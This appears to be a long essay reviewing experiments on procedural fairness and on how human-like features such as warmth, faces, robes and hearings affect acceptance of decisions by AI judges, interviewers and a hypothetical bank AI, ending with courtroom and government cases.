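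The plain versions in these experiments are often quite human-like already. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 68% of people found the chatbot somewhat or completely human-like without any special design. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. Both experiments compare a human-like system with a slightly more human-like one, so they provide little evidence about the difference between Clara and a grey box.

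Weak manipulations can't explain everything, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did see the advisers as more human. The timing of the advice may also matter. Tsuchiya and Baba had participants commit to an answer before seeing any advice, and people tend to stick to a first answer. Yazan and colleagues showed the chatbot's answer with the question, so participants could adopt it before they had formed a view. If timing explains the different results, Clara's manner would matter more in a bank that shows officers her verdict with the application than in one that makes them record their own decision first.

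## Perceived fairness when the judge is a machine

The people in those experiments could ignore the AI's advice, but an applicant whom Clara turns down for a loan can only accept the decision or contest it. She usually can't check whether it was right, because she doesn't have the bank's data on other borrowers. She can judge how the bank treated her, for instance whether it let her explain a gap in her employment history. If good treatment makes her accept the refusal, it may do so even if the refusal was wrong.

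### Why people care about procedure

In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded civil courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, an informal hearing whose result either side could reject. Cases then took longer to finish. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains that few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, but many people now chose a hearing over a private settlement, and the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. People most often said they chose a hearing because they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money.

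The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began research on this preference in the 1970s. They distinguished control over the outcome of a dispute from control over the process, meaning which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears.

| Procedure | Do the parties control the evidence and arguments? | Do they control the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Yes | Yes |
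| Mediation | Partly | Yes |
| Trial in which each side presents its case | Yes | No |
| Official who investigates and decides alone | No | No |

Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without using words like "lawyer" or "judge", and a strong majority thought the one resembling a trial was the fairest. Their explanation was that people who have to give up control over the outcome still want to influence it through the evidence. A loan system that reads a file and prints a decision belongs in the last row of the table, and adding a hearing would move it towards the row above. But their explanation implies that a hearing has no value if it cannot affect the outcome.

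Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another explanation in 1988. People depend on groups that could neglect or exclude them, so they treat an authority's behaviour as evidence of how the group regards them. They look for neutrality and good intentions, and for respect, which shows that they count as members. Being heard matters partly because it is a sign of respect. In one study of injury lawsuits that MacCoun reviews, people's satisfaction with the outcome depended more on how dignified they found the process than on how long the case took or what it cost them.

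If people want a hearing because it gives them influence, they should value one before any system that can use what they say. If they want it as a sign of their standing, a hearing before Clara should mean less, because she belongs to no group that could accept or reject them. MacCoun cites evidence that fair treatment matters more when it comes from a member of one's own group. Still, an applicant might take Clara's courtesy as the bank's. A machine could even have an advantage in neutrality. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers took over some of the work of judges, whom the public suspects of prejudice.

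### Being heard after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the two explanations against each other in 1990. In their experiment, some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set them a goal for a task, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, which supports Thibaut and Walker. But those who spoke afterwards still found it fairer than those who never spoke, even though their opinions had not improved the decision.

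People may not even need to speak to feel that a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If this holds for loans, a bank could get much of the benefit from a comment box even if few applicants used it. But people also have to feel that someone is listening. Avery and Quiñones found in 2002 that when people thought their words would have little influence, speaking up made the procedure seem *less* fair.

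People also tend to accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. MacCoun describes a study of arbitration in federal courts in nine US states, where either side could reject the result. Acceptance was more closely related to the perceived fairness of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). In a California survey, fair treatment by police and courts predicted acceptance of decisions (0.32) much better than compliance (0.06). These are correlations, and people already inclined to accept a decision may judge the procedure more favourably.

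A decision-maker's manner may also affect who complains. Researchers compared recordings of office visits to doctors who had faced malpractice claims and doctors who had not. Primary care doctors without claims spent more time with patients, joked more and asked for patients' opinions more often. They may also have made fewer mistakes, partly because they listened. The researchers found no such differences among surgeons.

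Across 45 studies, fair procedure mattered more to people who were unhappy with the outcome. Lind and Kees van den Bos explain this kind of result by arguing that people use the fairness of a procedure as a substitute for information they lack. In their experiments, having a say mattered less to people who knew what others had received, or who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. In another study, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. A fair procedure is therefore most likely to reassure people who can't tell whether the decision was wrong, which includes most loan applicants.

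### MacCoun's warning

MacCoun warns that authorities can easily distract people from unfair outcomes by making the procedure look fair. The review connects this with "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them. It also mentions a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman on con artists, who "cool the mark out" by helping their victim accept the loss and go home quietly.

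One of MacCoun's collaborators saw something similar in an injury lawsuit. The lawyers had agreed on a settlement in front of a judge, without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the plaintiff would refuse it and insist on a hearing. So the judge put on his robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. Its terms were set before she spoke, but she was free to refuse them, and the ceremony seems to have influenced her choice. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

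One reply is that being heard has value in itself. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view to present. Perhaps the woman cared more about telling a judge what had happened to her than about getting a larger payment, in which case she got what she wanted. Many people in New Jersey had the same priorities.

Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people preferred procedures that promised them the best outcome, but afterwards they judged procedures by how well they had been treated. This change makes it hard to say what people really want from a procedure. Tyler and colleagues trust the later view more, because it rests on experience and because people overestimate how self-interested they are. MacCoun suspects that the later view may also reflect people's efforts to accept a result they can't change.

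The reply is strongest when the person knows what the hearing can achieve. Someone who knows the result is settled and still wants to tell her story loses nothing by telling it. But the reply doesn't justify letting people believe their words might change the result when they can't. The legal theorist Lon Fuller also thought participation essential, but he meant presenting evidence and arguments for a decision in one's favour. Doing so is pointless once the decision has been made, so his view counts against hearings that can't change the outcome.

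MacCoun proposes studying the problem by comparing how people think a procedure affects the outcome with how it actually does. Researchers can do this without first agreeing on which outcomes are just. The comparison is close to the standard of calibrated trust. If a hearing convinces applicants that Clara considered their circumstances, their sense of fairness is well founded when she did, but not when the system ignored what they said.

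### A day in robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people value a hearing before a machine. In the first study, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the story, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on its lens, bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. He lost in every story, and in the robbery story he received the maximum sentence of 15 years.

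The researchers varied who decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning could be followed. In stories with an algorithm and a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions. In stories with interpretable reasoning, the decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor counted. The stories described both human and algorithmic decision-makers as highly competent.

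Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. A second study repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

| Change to the story | Effect in the first study | Effect in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of uninterpretable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

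All of these effects were statistically significant, but the kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. A human arbitrator who refused the refund was rated about 3.6 on average, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence was rated 4.4. Perhaps people distrust private arbitration, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The gap between human and algorithm was about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance, though one might expect the largest gap for sentencing because it calls for moral judgment.

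If Lind and Tyler are right about standing, a hearing should increase perceived fairness less when the judge is a machine. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points with a human judge and 0.13 with an algorithm, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Chen and colleagues made the second study larger partly to settle the question, and found that a hearing added 0.36 points with a human judge and 0.23 with an algorithm. This difference was not significant either.

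They conclude that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless, and the second study supports this. But it doesn't follow that people value it as much as a hearing before a human. In both studies, a hearing added less to perceived fairness when the judge was a machine. The average shortfall, weighted by the precision of each study, is about 0.17 points, which is on the edge of significance. The second study was also likely to detect a difference only if it was roughly as large as the one in the first study. First estimates are often too large, so the second study could have missed a smaller but real difference.

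To find out why people rated the algorithm as less fair, the researchers asked them how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective and whether John felt he'd had a good opportunity to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap in the second study, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and the opportunity to speak for 2.0%. People apparently rated the algorithm lower mainly because they thought it would decide less well, although they had just read that it predicted risk very accurately. If so, better evidence of accuracy should narrow the gap, and the resulting rise in perceived fairness would be justified.

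These percentages assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues call a strong assumption that is impossible to verify. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge, for example, might give it low marks on everything. The 2% means only that a lack of voice explains little of the difference between human and machine. People may still care a lot about being heard, since the hearing clearly raised their ratings. The 2% may also be an underestimate, because participants were judging a stranger's treatment, and a defendant who has just lost his own bail hearing may care more about whether anyone listened.

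### Real hearings and hearings for show

Chen and colleagues use the term "algorithmic offsetting" for improving a machine's procedure to make up for its lower perceived fairness. In the second study, the hearing and the interpretable decision together raised perceived fairness by about 0.58 points, as much as replacing the human with an algorithm lowered it. People rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

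A human who heard people out and explained the decision would still seem fairer than a machine that did the same, so the comparison matters only where the human wouldn't do both. Many officials have no time to hear everyone or explain each decision. If a bank's staff decide from the file and send a form letter, a machine that lets every applicant make their case and shows its reasoning might seem just as fair, and might actually be better.

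Whether a hearing makes a machine's decision better depends on what the machine does with what people say. Participants in these studies had no reason to doubt that the hearing gave the algorithm information, because the scenario said it did. A bank could tell its applicants the same thing and discard the transcripts, and they would have no way of knowing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that designers might use offsetting to deceive people, with long hearings that never change the outcome or explanations that are soothing but false.

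In a hypothetical example, a bank's AI called Clara declines 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. When applicants get no hearing, 30% of those wrongly refused appeal, and the bank corrects their cases. The bank then adds a chat in which applicants can explain their circumstances. Applicants find this so fair that, of those still wrongly refused, only 15% appeal.

| | Errors corrected after the hearing | Errors corrected on appeal | Errors left |
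|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Hearing for show | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Hearing that corrects 40 errors | 40 | 9 | 51 |

Applicants are equally satisfied with both kinds of hearing, and the appeal rate falls by half in both. A bank that measured only satisfaction and appeals would count both as successes, though the hearing for show leaves 15 more people wrongly refused than no hearing at all. (The example assumes that the real hearing doesn't introduce new errors, for instance by persuading Clara to lend to people who will default.)

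Researchers with access to the system can test whether a hearing is only for show by running the system on the same files with and without the applicants' statements. If the decisions never differ, the hearing is for show. If they do differ, researchers still have to check whether the statements made the decisions better, because a system that favours fluent or tearful applicants would also change its decisions. The algorithm in the stories evaluated John's emotions, which wouldn't obviously help it predict whether he would flee before trial.

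This test is much harder to run on people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Chen and colleagues quote, points out that one can't reliably ask a human judge to decide the same case twice with one detail changed. An observer could only guess how closely the judge in the empty courtroom listened, if at all. So although a machine's hearing is easy to fake, an auditor can check it more easily than a human judge's.

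Explanations allow a similar test. If Clara's flowchart shows that a gap in employment led her to reject a loan applicant, removing the gap from the file should change the decision. But people can also use genuine explanations to game the system. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who paints a red car black after learning that a robot judge fines flashy cars more heavily. If applicants learn to change details that correlate with repaying a loan but don't affect it, Clara's predictions will get worse even as her decisions seem fairer.

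### Comparing human, machine and mixed judges

If a human-like machine can convey respect better than a plain one, fair treatment from it should matter more. *The importance of procedural justice in Human–Machine Interactions* (Ötting and Maier, 2018) tested this in two experiments, with 149 and 145 people. A human team leader, a humanoid robot or a computer system allocated new tasks or training to employees, using either a fair or an unfair procedure. The researchers predicted that fairness would affect people's attitudes and behaviour most when the human decided, less when the robot did and least when the computer did.

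Fair procedure had significant effects in both experiments, but the researchers found no evidence that these effects depended on whether a person or a machine decided. They conclude that people react to fair and unfair treatment in the same way from either. This conclusion is too strong, because each combination of conditions had only about 25 people. Chen and colleagues estimated that they would need about 5,000 people to have a good chance of finding out whether a hearing mattered less with an algorithm. The results do suggest that a humanoid body doesn't greatly change how people respond to fair treatment.

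Human involvement in a decision may affect its perceived fairness more than how humanlike the machine seems. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate the fairness of a legal decision after telling them it came from a human, an AI or the two together. People rated the AI's decision as significantly less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved. They rated the joint decision much like the human's.

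Demir and colleagues take this as a sign that human oversight remains critical. But they varied what people believed about the source, so the experiment shows only that a decision seems fairer when people are told a human took part. It would presumably seem just as fair if the human had approved the AI's answer without reading the file. As with a hearing, judging the value of oversight would require knowing how often the human changes the AI's decision and whether the changes improve it.

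People who face a penalty themselves don't always prefer a human judge. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) used a public good game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund and can gain by letting others contribute instead. Either a human or an algorithm punished players who broke the rules. Rule-breakers preferred the algorithm when their violation was serious and they didn't know how severe the penalty would be, possibly because they expected an angry human to be harsher.

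Players considered human and algorithmic penalties about equally fair, except that they thought a milder penalty was fairer when a human judge chose it. They may have been grateful for a lower fine, or people may see leniency as a sign of goodwill when it comes from someone who could have been harsher. A machine that displayed mercy might get some of the same credit. The general preference for humans in the studies by Chen and colleagues did not appear, perhaps because the game had clear rules and smaller stakes than a prison sentence.

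*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether people would adopt a judge's view over a machine's, which the experiments above did not. It was conducted in Japan, where citizens join professional judges in deciding sentences. In two online experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 people, participants read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). An experienced judge recommended one and an AI trained on case law recommended the other.

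Half the participants read about a defendant with mitigating circumstances. In one experiment, she had killed a husband who regularly beat her, and in the other, he had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer and wanted to die. The researchers expected people to side with the judge in these cases, because they would doubt that an AI could understand them. (In an earlier experiment by Watamura and others, people had accepted a robot judge that showed empathy as readily as a human one.)

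Ratings did not differ significantly by who recommended which sentence, with or without mitigating circumstances. The circumstances made a large difference, lowering the average rating from 5.2 to 3.4 in one experiment and from 6.0 to 3.6 in the other. The analysis included only the 787 and 860 participants who correctly answered three questions about the story, which excluded more than half of the original participants. The remaining samples gave the researchers a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or just under half a point on the scale.

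Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants deferred equally to the judge and the AI. But the two always disagreed, so the results would look the same if participants had ignored both and decided from the story alone. Distinguishing equal deference from none would require a group that saw no recommendation, or one that saw the judge and the AI agree. The study does provide evidence against a strong preference for the human judge. It can't show whether participants would have followed a mistaken recommendation from either, because neither recommended sentence was clearly wrong.

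## Faces, robes and manner on a machine that decides

Most of the experiments on procedural fairness changed who made the decision or whether anyone listened. But a bank that already lets Clara make its decisions still has to choose how Clara looks, speaks and dresses when turning people down. In the cleanest experiment on that choice, by Lau and colleagues, everyone got the same rejection from an AI interviewer, and only the interviewer's apparent race and sex differed.

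### One rejection, four faces

The researchers recruited people online in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States for a mock interview for a customer support job. In a video call lasting about three minutes, an avatar asked each person four questions, such as how they would handle a frustrated customer, and followed up when an answer was short or unclear. Participants rated their trust in the interviewer, then watched a prerecorded video in which the same avatar rejected them regardless of their answers.

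The four avatars were a black man, a black woman, a white man and a white woman, all in professional clothes, with the same background and voice settings. The 215 people in the analysis identified as black or white and as women or men, so each matched the avatar on both race and gender, on only one, or on neither. The fairness ratings below concern the outcome, not the procedure.

| Shared with the avatar | People | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
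|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 51 | 2.92 |
| Race only | 54 | 2.62 |
| Gender only | 57 | 2.64 |
| Neither | 53 | 2.90 |

People who shared one characteristic with the avatar rated the outcome about 0.28 points less fair than everyone else did, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations (p = 0.030). On average, people disagreed that their ethnicity had influenced how the avatar treated them, but those whose race differed from the avatar's disagreed less than those whose race matched (2.19 against 1.82 out of 5, p = 0.027). Each effect explains only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

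All four avatars were photorealistic and behaved the same way, so the idea that people trust a machine more when it seems more human predicts no difference between the groups. A preference for one's own group doesn't explain the results either. Lau and colleagues point to research suggesting that people look more closely at someone who belongs to their group in one respect but not another.

An especially friendly face can't easily explain the dip, since each avatar fully matched some participants and shared nothing with others. Before the decision, people rated the black avatars higher than the white ones for cognitive trust (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7) and were more willing to do another AI interview. This may have had more to do with the particular faces than with race, since there were only two black faces and two white ones.

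The evidence for the dip is also fairly weak. Lau and colleagues report 24 tests of whether matching affected trust, fairness, suspicion of bias, the tone of people's answers or where they looked. Four were significant, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.038, when chance alone would produce about one. They also asked how fair the procedure was but report results only for the outcome.

An earlier study by Biswas and others, which Lau and colleagues discuss, used pre-recorded interview questions and found that the avatar's race and gender had no overall effect. The study didn't examine whether the avatar's race and gender matched the applicant's. Lau and colleagues would also have found no effect on fairness if they had looked only at race or only at gender.

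If the dip is real, a bank can't avoid it by giving Clara a different face. Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply for loans. Whichever of the four faces Clara has, half of the applicants will share her race or her gender but not both. Lau and colleagues suggest that companies could let applicants choose from several avatars, including more neutral ones. This might make rejections seem fairer, whether or not they were right.

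Trust was high in all four groups, at about 5.5 out of 7. Becker (2026) writes in a press release for the Technical University of Munich that applicants trusted the avatars only until the rejection, but the researchers measured trust only before it. Participants couldn't have known then that the interviewer would reject all of them, whatever they said. The conversation gave them some reason to think the AI could follow an answer, but no reason to think it could pick good employees. The rejection surprised one participant because the avatar had said their answers were good.

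The experiment had no faceless interviewer, so it can't show how much of this trust came from having a face. It also can't support the researchers' suggestion that people are less forgiving of photorealistic avatars than of plain computers. They base this on contrasting their results with older research, in which people judged coercive computers to be less unjust than coercive humans.

### Warmth from an interviewer or a judge

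Warmth has had more consistent effects on how people judge a machine's decisions. In *How do avatar characteristics affect applicants' interactional justice perceptions*, Min, Sun and colleagues gave 465 people scenarios in which an avatar conducted a job interview. They varied the avatar's appearance, its style of speech and how informative its feedback was. They measured whether people felt the avatar treated applicants with respect (interpersonal justice) and explained itself adequately (informational justice). Avatars that looked warm and cheerful, expressed feelings and gave informative feedback scored higher on both.

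Unlike the other two features, feedback isn't a human-like trapping. An applicant who hears that she was rejected for lack of experience can check whether the interviewer overlooked a job on her CV. A cheerful face gives her no such information, so if it makes her think the interviewer explained its decision better, she is mistaken. A company that adopts all three features should therefore find out which of them is making applicants happier, since only the feedback helps them catch mistakes.

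In *Empathetic robot judge, we trust you*, Watamura, Ioku and colleagues tested whether an AI judge benefits from showing empathy. In December 2022, 738 people in Japan each watched one of four videos of a criminal trial, and the analysis covers 531 of the participants. The judge was either a human or an AI and either showed empathy or did not. Ioku (2025) explains in *法とAI の心理学* ("The psychology of law and AI") that the team used videos, each about five minutes long, because written stories leave out a judge's expression and tone of voice.

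Participants trusted the judge more when it showed empathy, whether it was human or AI. Those who trusted it more also viewed the ruling more favorably and were more willing to accept AI judges. Participants found the same sympathetic remarks more empathetic when they came from the human judge.

The effect of empathy on trust is fairly secure because it comes from a randomised comparison. The link between trust and approval of the ruling is less secure, since people who agreed with the ruling may have trusted the judge for that reason. The experiment varied only the kind of judge and its empathy, so it can't show whether viewers would have approved of a bad ruling delivered kindly.

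Watamura (2026), in *Toward an integration of law and psychology*, concludes that perceived warmth may be important if courts combine human and AI judges. Ioku hopes that empathy could give an AI judge humanity as well as objectivity, and wants specialists in law, psychology and ethics to decide how much empathy a machine should be allowed to show. But a kind tone doesn't make a sentence more humane. An AI could tell a defendant that it understands how much she has suffered and then give her suffering no weight. A court could check for this by running the same case without the mitigating facts and seeing whether the sentence changes.

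### How a robot's looks affect moral judgments

Appearance can also affect whether people approve of what a machine does to someone else. In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues reported that people judged choices in moral dilemmas as less moral when the robot making them had an eerily human face. This happened whether the robot sacrificed one person to save several or refused to. A follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), found a more complicated pattern.

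In its first study, 624 people read a set of such dilemmas beside a full-length photograph of the decision-maker, which was either a human or one of four robots. Half read that the decision-maker had sacrificed someone, and half that it had refused. This choice mattered far more than the decision-maker's appearance. Averaged over both choices, appearance made no significant difference, because two effects cancelled each other out.

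People rated the decision to sacrifice someone as less moral when one of the two creepiest robots made it than when the human or a pleasant-looking robot did. They rated the refusal to sacrifice someone as more moral when it came from one of the creepy robots. Both differences averaged about a third of a point on a seven-point scale and were only just statistically significant.

The robot that contributed most to this pattern looked very mechanical, so the results don't show that people rate a robot lower for resembling a human. It was creepier than two of the other robots but less creepy than the most human-like one. Creepiness doesn't fully explain the pattern, because adjusting for it removed the difference for sacrifices but not for refusals.

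Expectations may partly explain this. Before reading about each figure's choices, participants rated how moral it looked. They judged the human's decision to sacrifice someone more moral than the same decision by the creepy robots, but it fell further below what they had expected. The creepiest robot's decision to sacrifice someone was about as moral as they had expected. If this applies to banks, a kind face might make Clara's refusals seem more acceptable than a sinister one would, but also more disappointing.

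A second study used computer-generated faces with 221 visitors to a public library in Finland and found no effect of appearance. The paper attributes this to the images not being photorealistic. But even the choice between sacrifice and refusal, which had the largest effect in the first study, had no significant effect in this one, so the second study may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small effect of faces.

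The same paper describes contrasting research by Malle and others, in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for standing by than for sacrificing someone, but blamed a humanoid robot much as they would a human. A human look may therefore change which standards people apply as well as how strictly they apply them.

These studies show that people can judge the same choice differently because of how the decision-maker looks. The differences were small, and their direction depended on what the machine decided. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, the studies can't show that a face leads people to accept mistakes.

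### Robes, gavels and court buildings

The evidence on judges' robes comes from human courts. *Losing, but Accepting* (2014) reports an experiment on why people accept US Supreme Court rulings they dislike. The experiment used a nationally representative sample of Americans and tested the effect of seeing symbols of judicial authority, including the robe, the gavel and the court's cathedral-like building.

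People who had seen the symbols could be just as disappointed by a ruling, but being more disappointed no longer made them more willing to challenge the Court, although one would expect it to.

This is the effect to worry about if an AI judge wore a robe. People who dislike a ruling have the strongest reason to look for a mistake in it. If a robe keeps them from acting on their disappointment, some mistakes that an appeal would have corrected will stand. The robe might also prevent appeals against correct rulings, which take time and money. We can't tell from the experiment how these two effects compare, because disappointment with a ruling is a poor guide to whether it was wrong.

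The symbols' effects depended on how much people already supported the Court. Among those who had known little about it, the symbols strengthened the link between supporting the Court and accepting its rulings. The robe and the building seem to work partly by reminding people of an institution they already respect. An AI judge in an established court could benefit from that respect. Clara probably couldn't, because people don't expect a judge in a bank, and a robe might make her look ridiculous. The experiment tested the symbols together, so it doesn't show what effect a robe has without a courthouse.

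One of the researchers, James Gibson, had earlier asked in *Does Knowing What's Under the Judicial Hood Threaten the Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (2009) whether such symbols teach people a false view of how judges decide. People often associate these symbols with the idea that judges merely apply laws that others have made. Gibson calls this idea a powerful source of legitimacy for a court that doesn't answer to voters.

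A robed AI could make this misunderstanding worse, because many people already think of machines as objective and might conclude that the system was simply looking up the law. But a system that recommends bail by predicting who will flee is making a statistical guess, not applying a rule that a legislature wrote, and the defendant has good reason to ask how often such guesses are wrong.

### Robots in the pulpit

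In 2019, the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto, which is more than 400 years old, introduced Mindar, a robot preacher that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues tested whether people find such preachers credible.

In the first of their three studies, the researchers surveyed visitors who had just heard either the robot Mindar or a human preacher. They excluded 24 people who had come to see the robot, which left 398. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate any part of it to the temple. The Medical Republic's *Gimme that old time human-mediated religion* reports that 80% of those who had heard the human gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors also found the robot less credible than the human preacher.

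This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't decide who heard which preacher, and the sermons differed. Mindar always gave the same 25-minute talk, with special effects, while the human preachers varied theirs. The second study avoided both problems by randomly assigning 239 people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human. The robot again seemed less credible, and so did the temple when the robot preached. This suggests that a court might damage its own reputation by appointing a machine.

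In the third study, which involved no robot body, 274 American Christians read a sermon after being told that either a human preacher or an advanced AI program had written it (Medical Xpress, 2023). Readers found the supposed AI sermon less credible because they thought an AI was less able to think or feel like a human.

Jackson and colleagues explain these results with the theory that people tend to believe someone who takes a risk or makes a sacrifice for a belief, as when a person shows that a mushroom is safe by eating it. A priest's celibacy also shows commitment. A robot has nothing to give up, so it can't show commitment this way, even if it looks sacred.

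The theory doesn't obviously apply to judges. People want a judge to know the law and apply it impartially, and a machine might do both without believing in anything. A robed AI judge could therefore do better than a robot preacher. But coaching doesn't require faith either, and in the coaching experiment described earlier, people kept practising more than twice as long for a human as for a robot.

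None of the three preacher studies compared a robot with religious trappings to one without them. Mindar's appearance may have made people give more than they would have after hearing a plain machine, even though they gave less than after hearing a human. To find out what a sign of office adds to a machine, researchers have to show people the same machine with and without it.

### An experiment with a robed AI judge

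No published experiment seems to have put an AI judge in a robe and varied whether its rulings were right. Researchers could run one using an ordinary online job. Participants would type out handwritten receipts for a bonus, which they would earn if they made fewer than five mistakes, and an AI judge would rule on whether they had earned it. Some refusals would be correct, while others would rest on correct entries counted as mistakes, which participants could see if they opened a marked copy of their work.

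Participants could accept a refusal or pay a small fee to appeal. A person would then check the marked copy, decide every appeal correctly and refund the fee to anyone who won. This gave participants a reason to appeal only wrong rulings.

The judge would have the same face, voice and words throughout, but would wear a robe for some participants and a business suit for others. Using a suit instead of casual clothes would help separate the effect of judicial office from the effect of formal clothing, which might itself make an avatar seem more competent. A third group would read the same rulings as plain text.

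Suppose the judge wrongly refuses the bonus to 100 people in each group and rightly refuses it to another 100. The invented figures below show two ways the robe could reduce appeals.

| | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against right refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Robe that stops people from checking | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Robe that deters only groundless appeals | 60 | 15 | 75 |

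In the second row, the robe leaves 30 more people without money they have earned. In the third, it harms nobody and saves 15 people from losing a fee. Researchers who counted only total appeals would see a fall in both cases. The software should also record who opens the marked copy, because people may not know whether the robe is making them defer.

A real robe would probably have a smaller effect than the one in the second row. Suppose it lowered appeals against wrong refusals from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 385 wrongly refused people with each outfit. They would need more people to show that the robe lowers appeals against wrong refusals more than appeals against right ones. If appeals against right refusals stayed at 30%, they would need about 710 people in each of the four combinations of outfit and ruling, or more than 2,800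 in total.

The researchers should also vary the judge's overall accuracy and let participants learn it from practice rulings, to see whether the robe makes people less sensitive to accuracy. A short questionnaire beforehand about support for the courts would show whether the robe mainly affects people who already respect them, as the Supreme Court experiment suggests.

The same set-up could test a warm manner instead of a robe. In the experiment on financial advice by Reani and colleagues, a change of manner did more than a photograph to make the adviser seem human, so manner would be a better first choice than a new face. The set-up could also include a human judge on video, wearing a robe for some participants and a suit for others. If the robe reduced appeals against the human judge's decisions but not against the AI's, that would be good evidence that a robe alone can't give a machine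 the authority of a judge's office.

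## Evidence from courts, governments and everyday use

Some courts and governments already use human-like AI to address the public. In 2026, an appeals court found that an AI likeness of a dead man had influenced a prison sentence. Unlike most experiments, these cases involve real institutions and sometimes real penalties. But nobody presented the same words to similar people without the face and voice, so we can't tell from these cases how much effect the human-like trappings had.

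### Official avatars in Arizona and Albania

In March 2025, the Arizona Supreme Court introduced two AI-generated presenters, Daniel and Victoria, who summarise its rulings in short online videos. The court wanted to help the public understand its decisions and to build confidence in the courts. The Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* notes that courts elsewhere have mostly used AI for administrative tasks, legal research and case preparation.

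The justices still decide every case, so a viewer who trusts Victoria isn't trusting an AI's judgment. But a summary could mislead the viewer by leaving out an exception or misstating who won. A pleasant presenter might also make people more willing to accept a ruling they dislike, as the robe and gavel seem to do for the US Supreme Court. The court could test this by showing some visitors the video and others the same script as text, then asking both groups what the ruling means and whether they accept it.

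Albania went further by giving an AI a title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system shown as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would keep corruption out of government contracts. But under the president's decree, Rama was responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the government gave no details at the time about how people would oversee its work.

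The case for Diella rests on the belief that machines are impartial. If Sundar is right, Diella's face and dress could weaken that belief. Whether the right company wins a contract depends on who writes the criteria and checks the bids, not on Diella's dress or the belief that machines are impartial. No published study seems to have compared public trust in Diella, or in the Arizona presenters, with trust in a plain version.

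### The Pelkey sentencing

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, reports that the jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. An earlier jury had also found him guilty, but its verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone.

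Judge Todd Lang sentenced Horcasitas on 1 May 2025. According to Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025), nearly 50 people had sent the court written statements about Pelkey, and ten spoke at the hearing. A video came last. In it, an avatar with Pelkey's face and voice introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot*, 2025).

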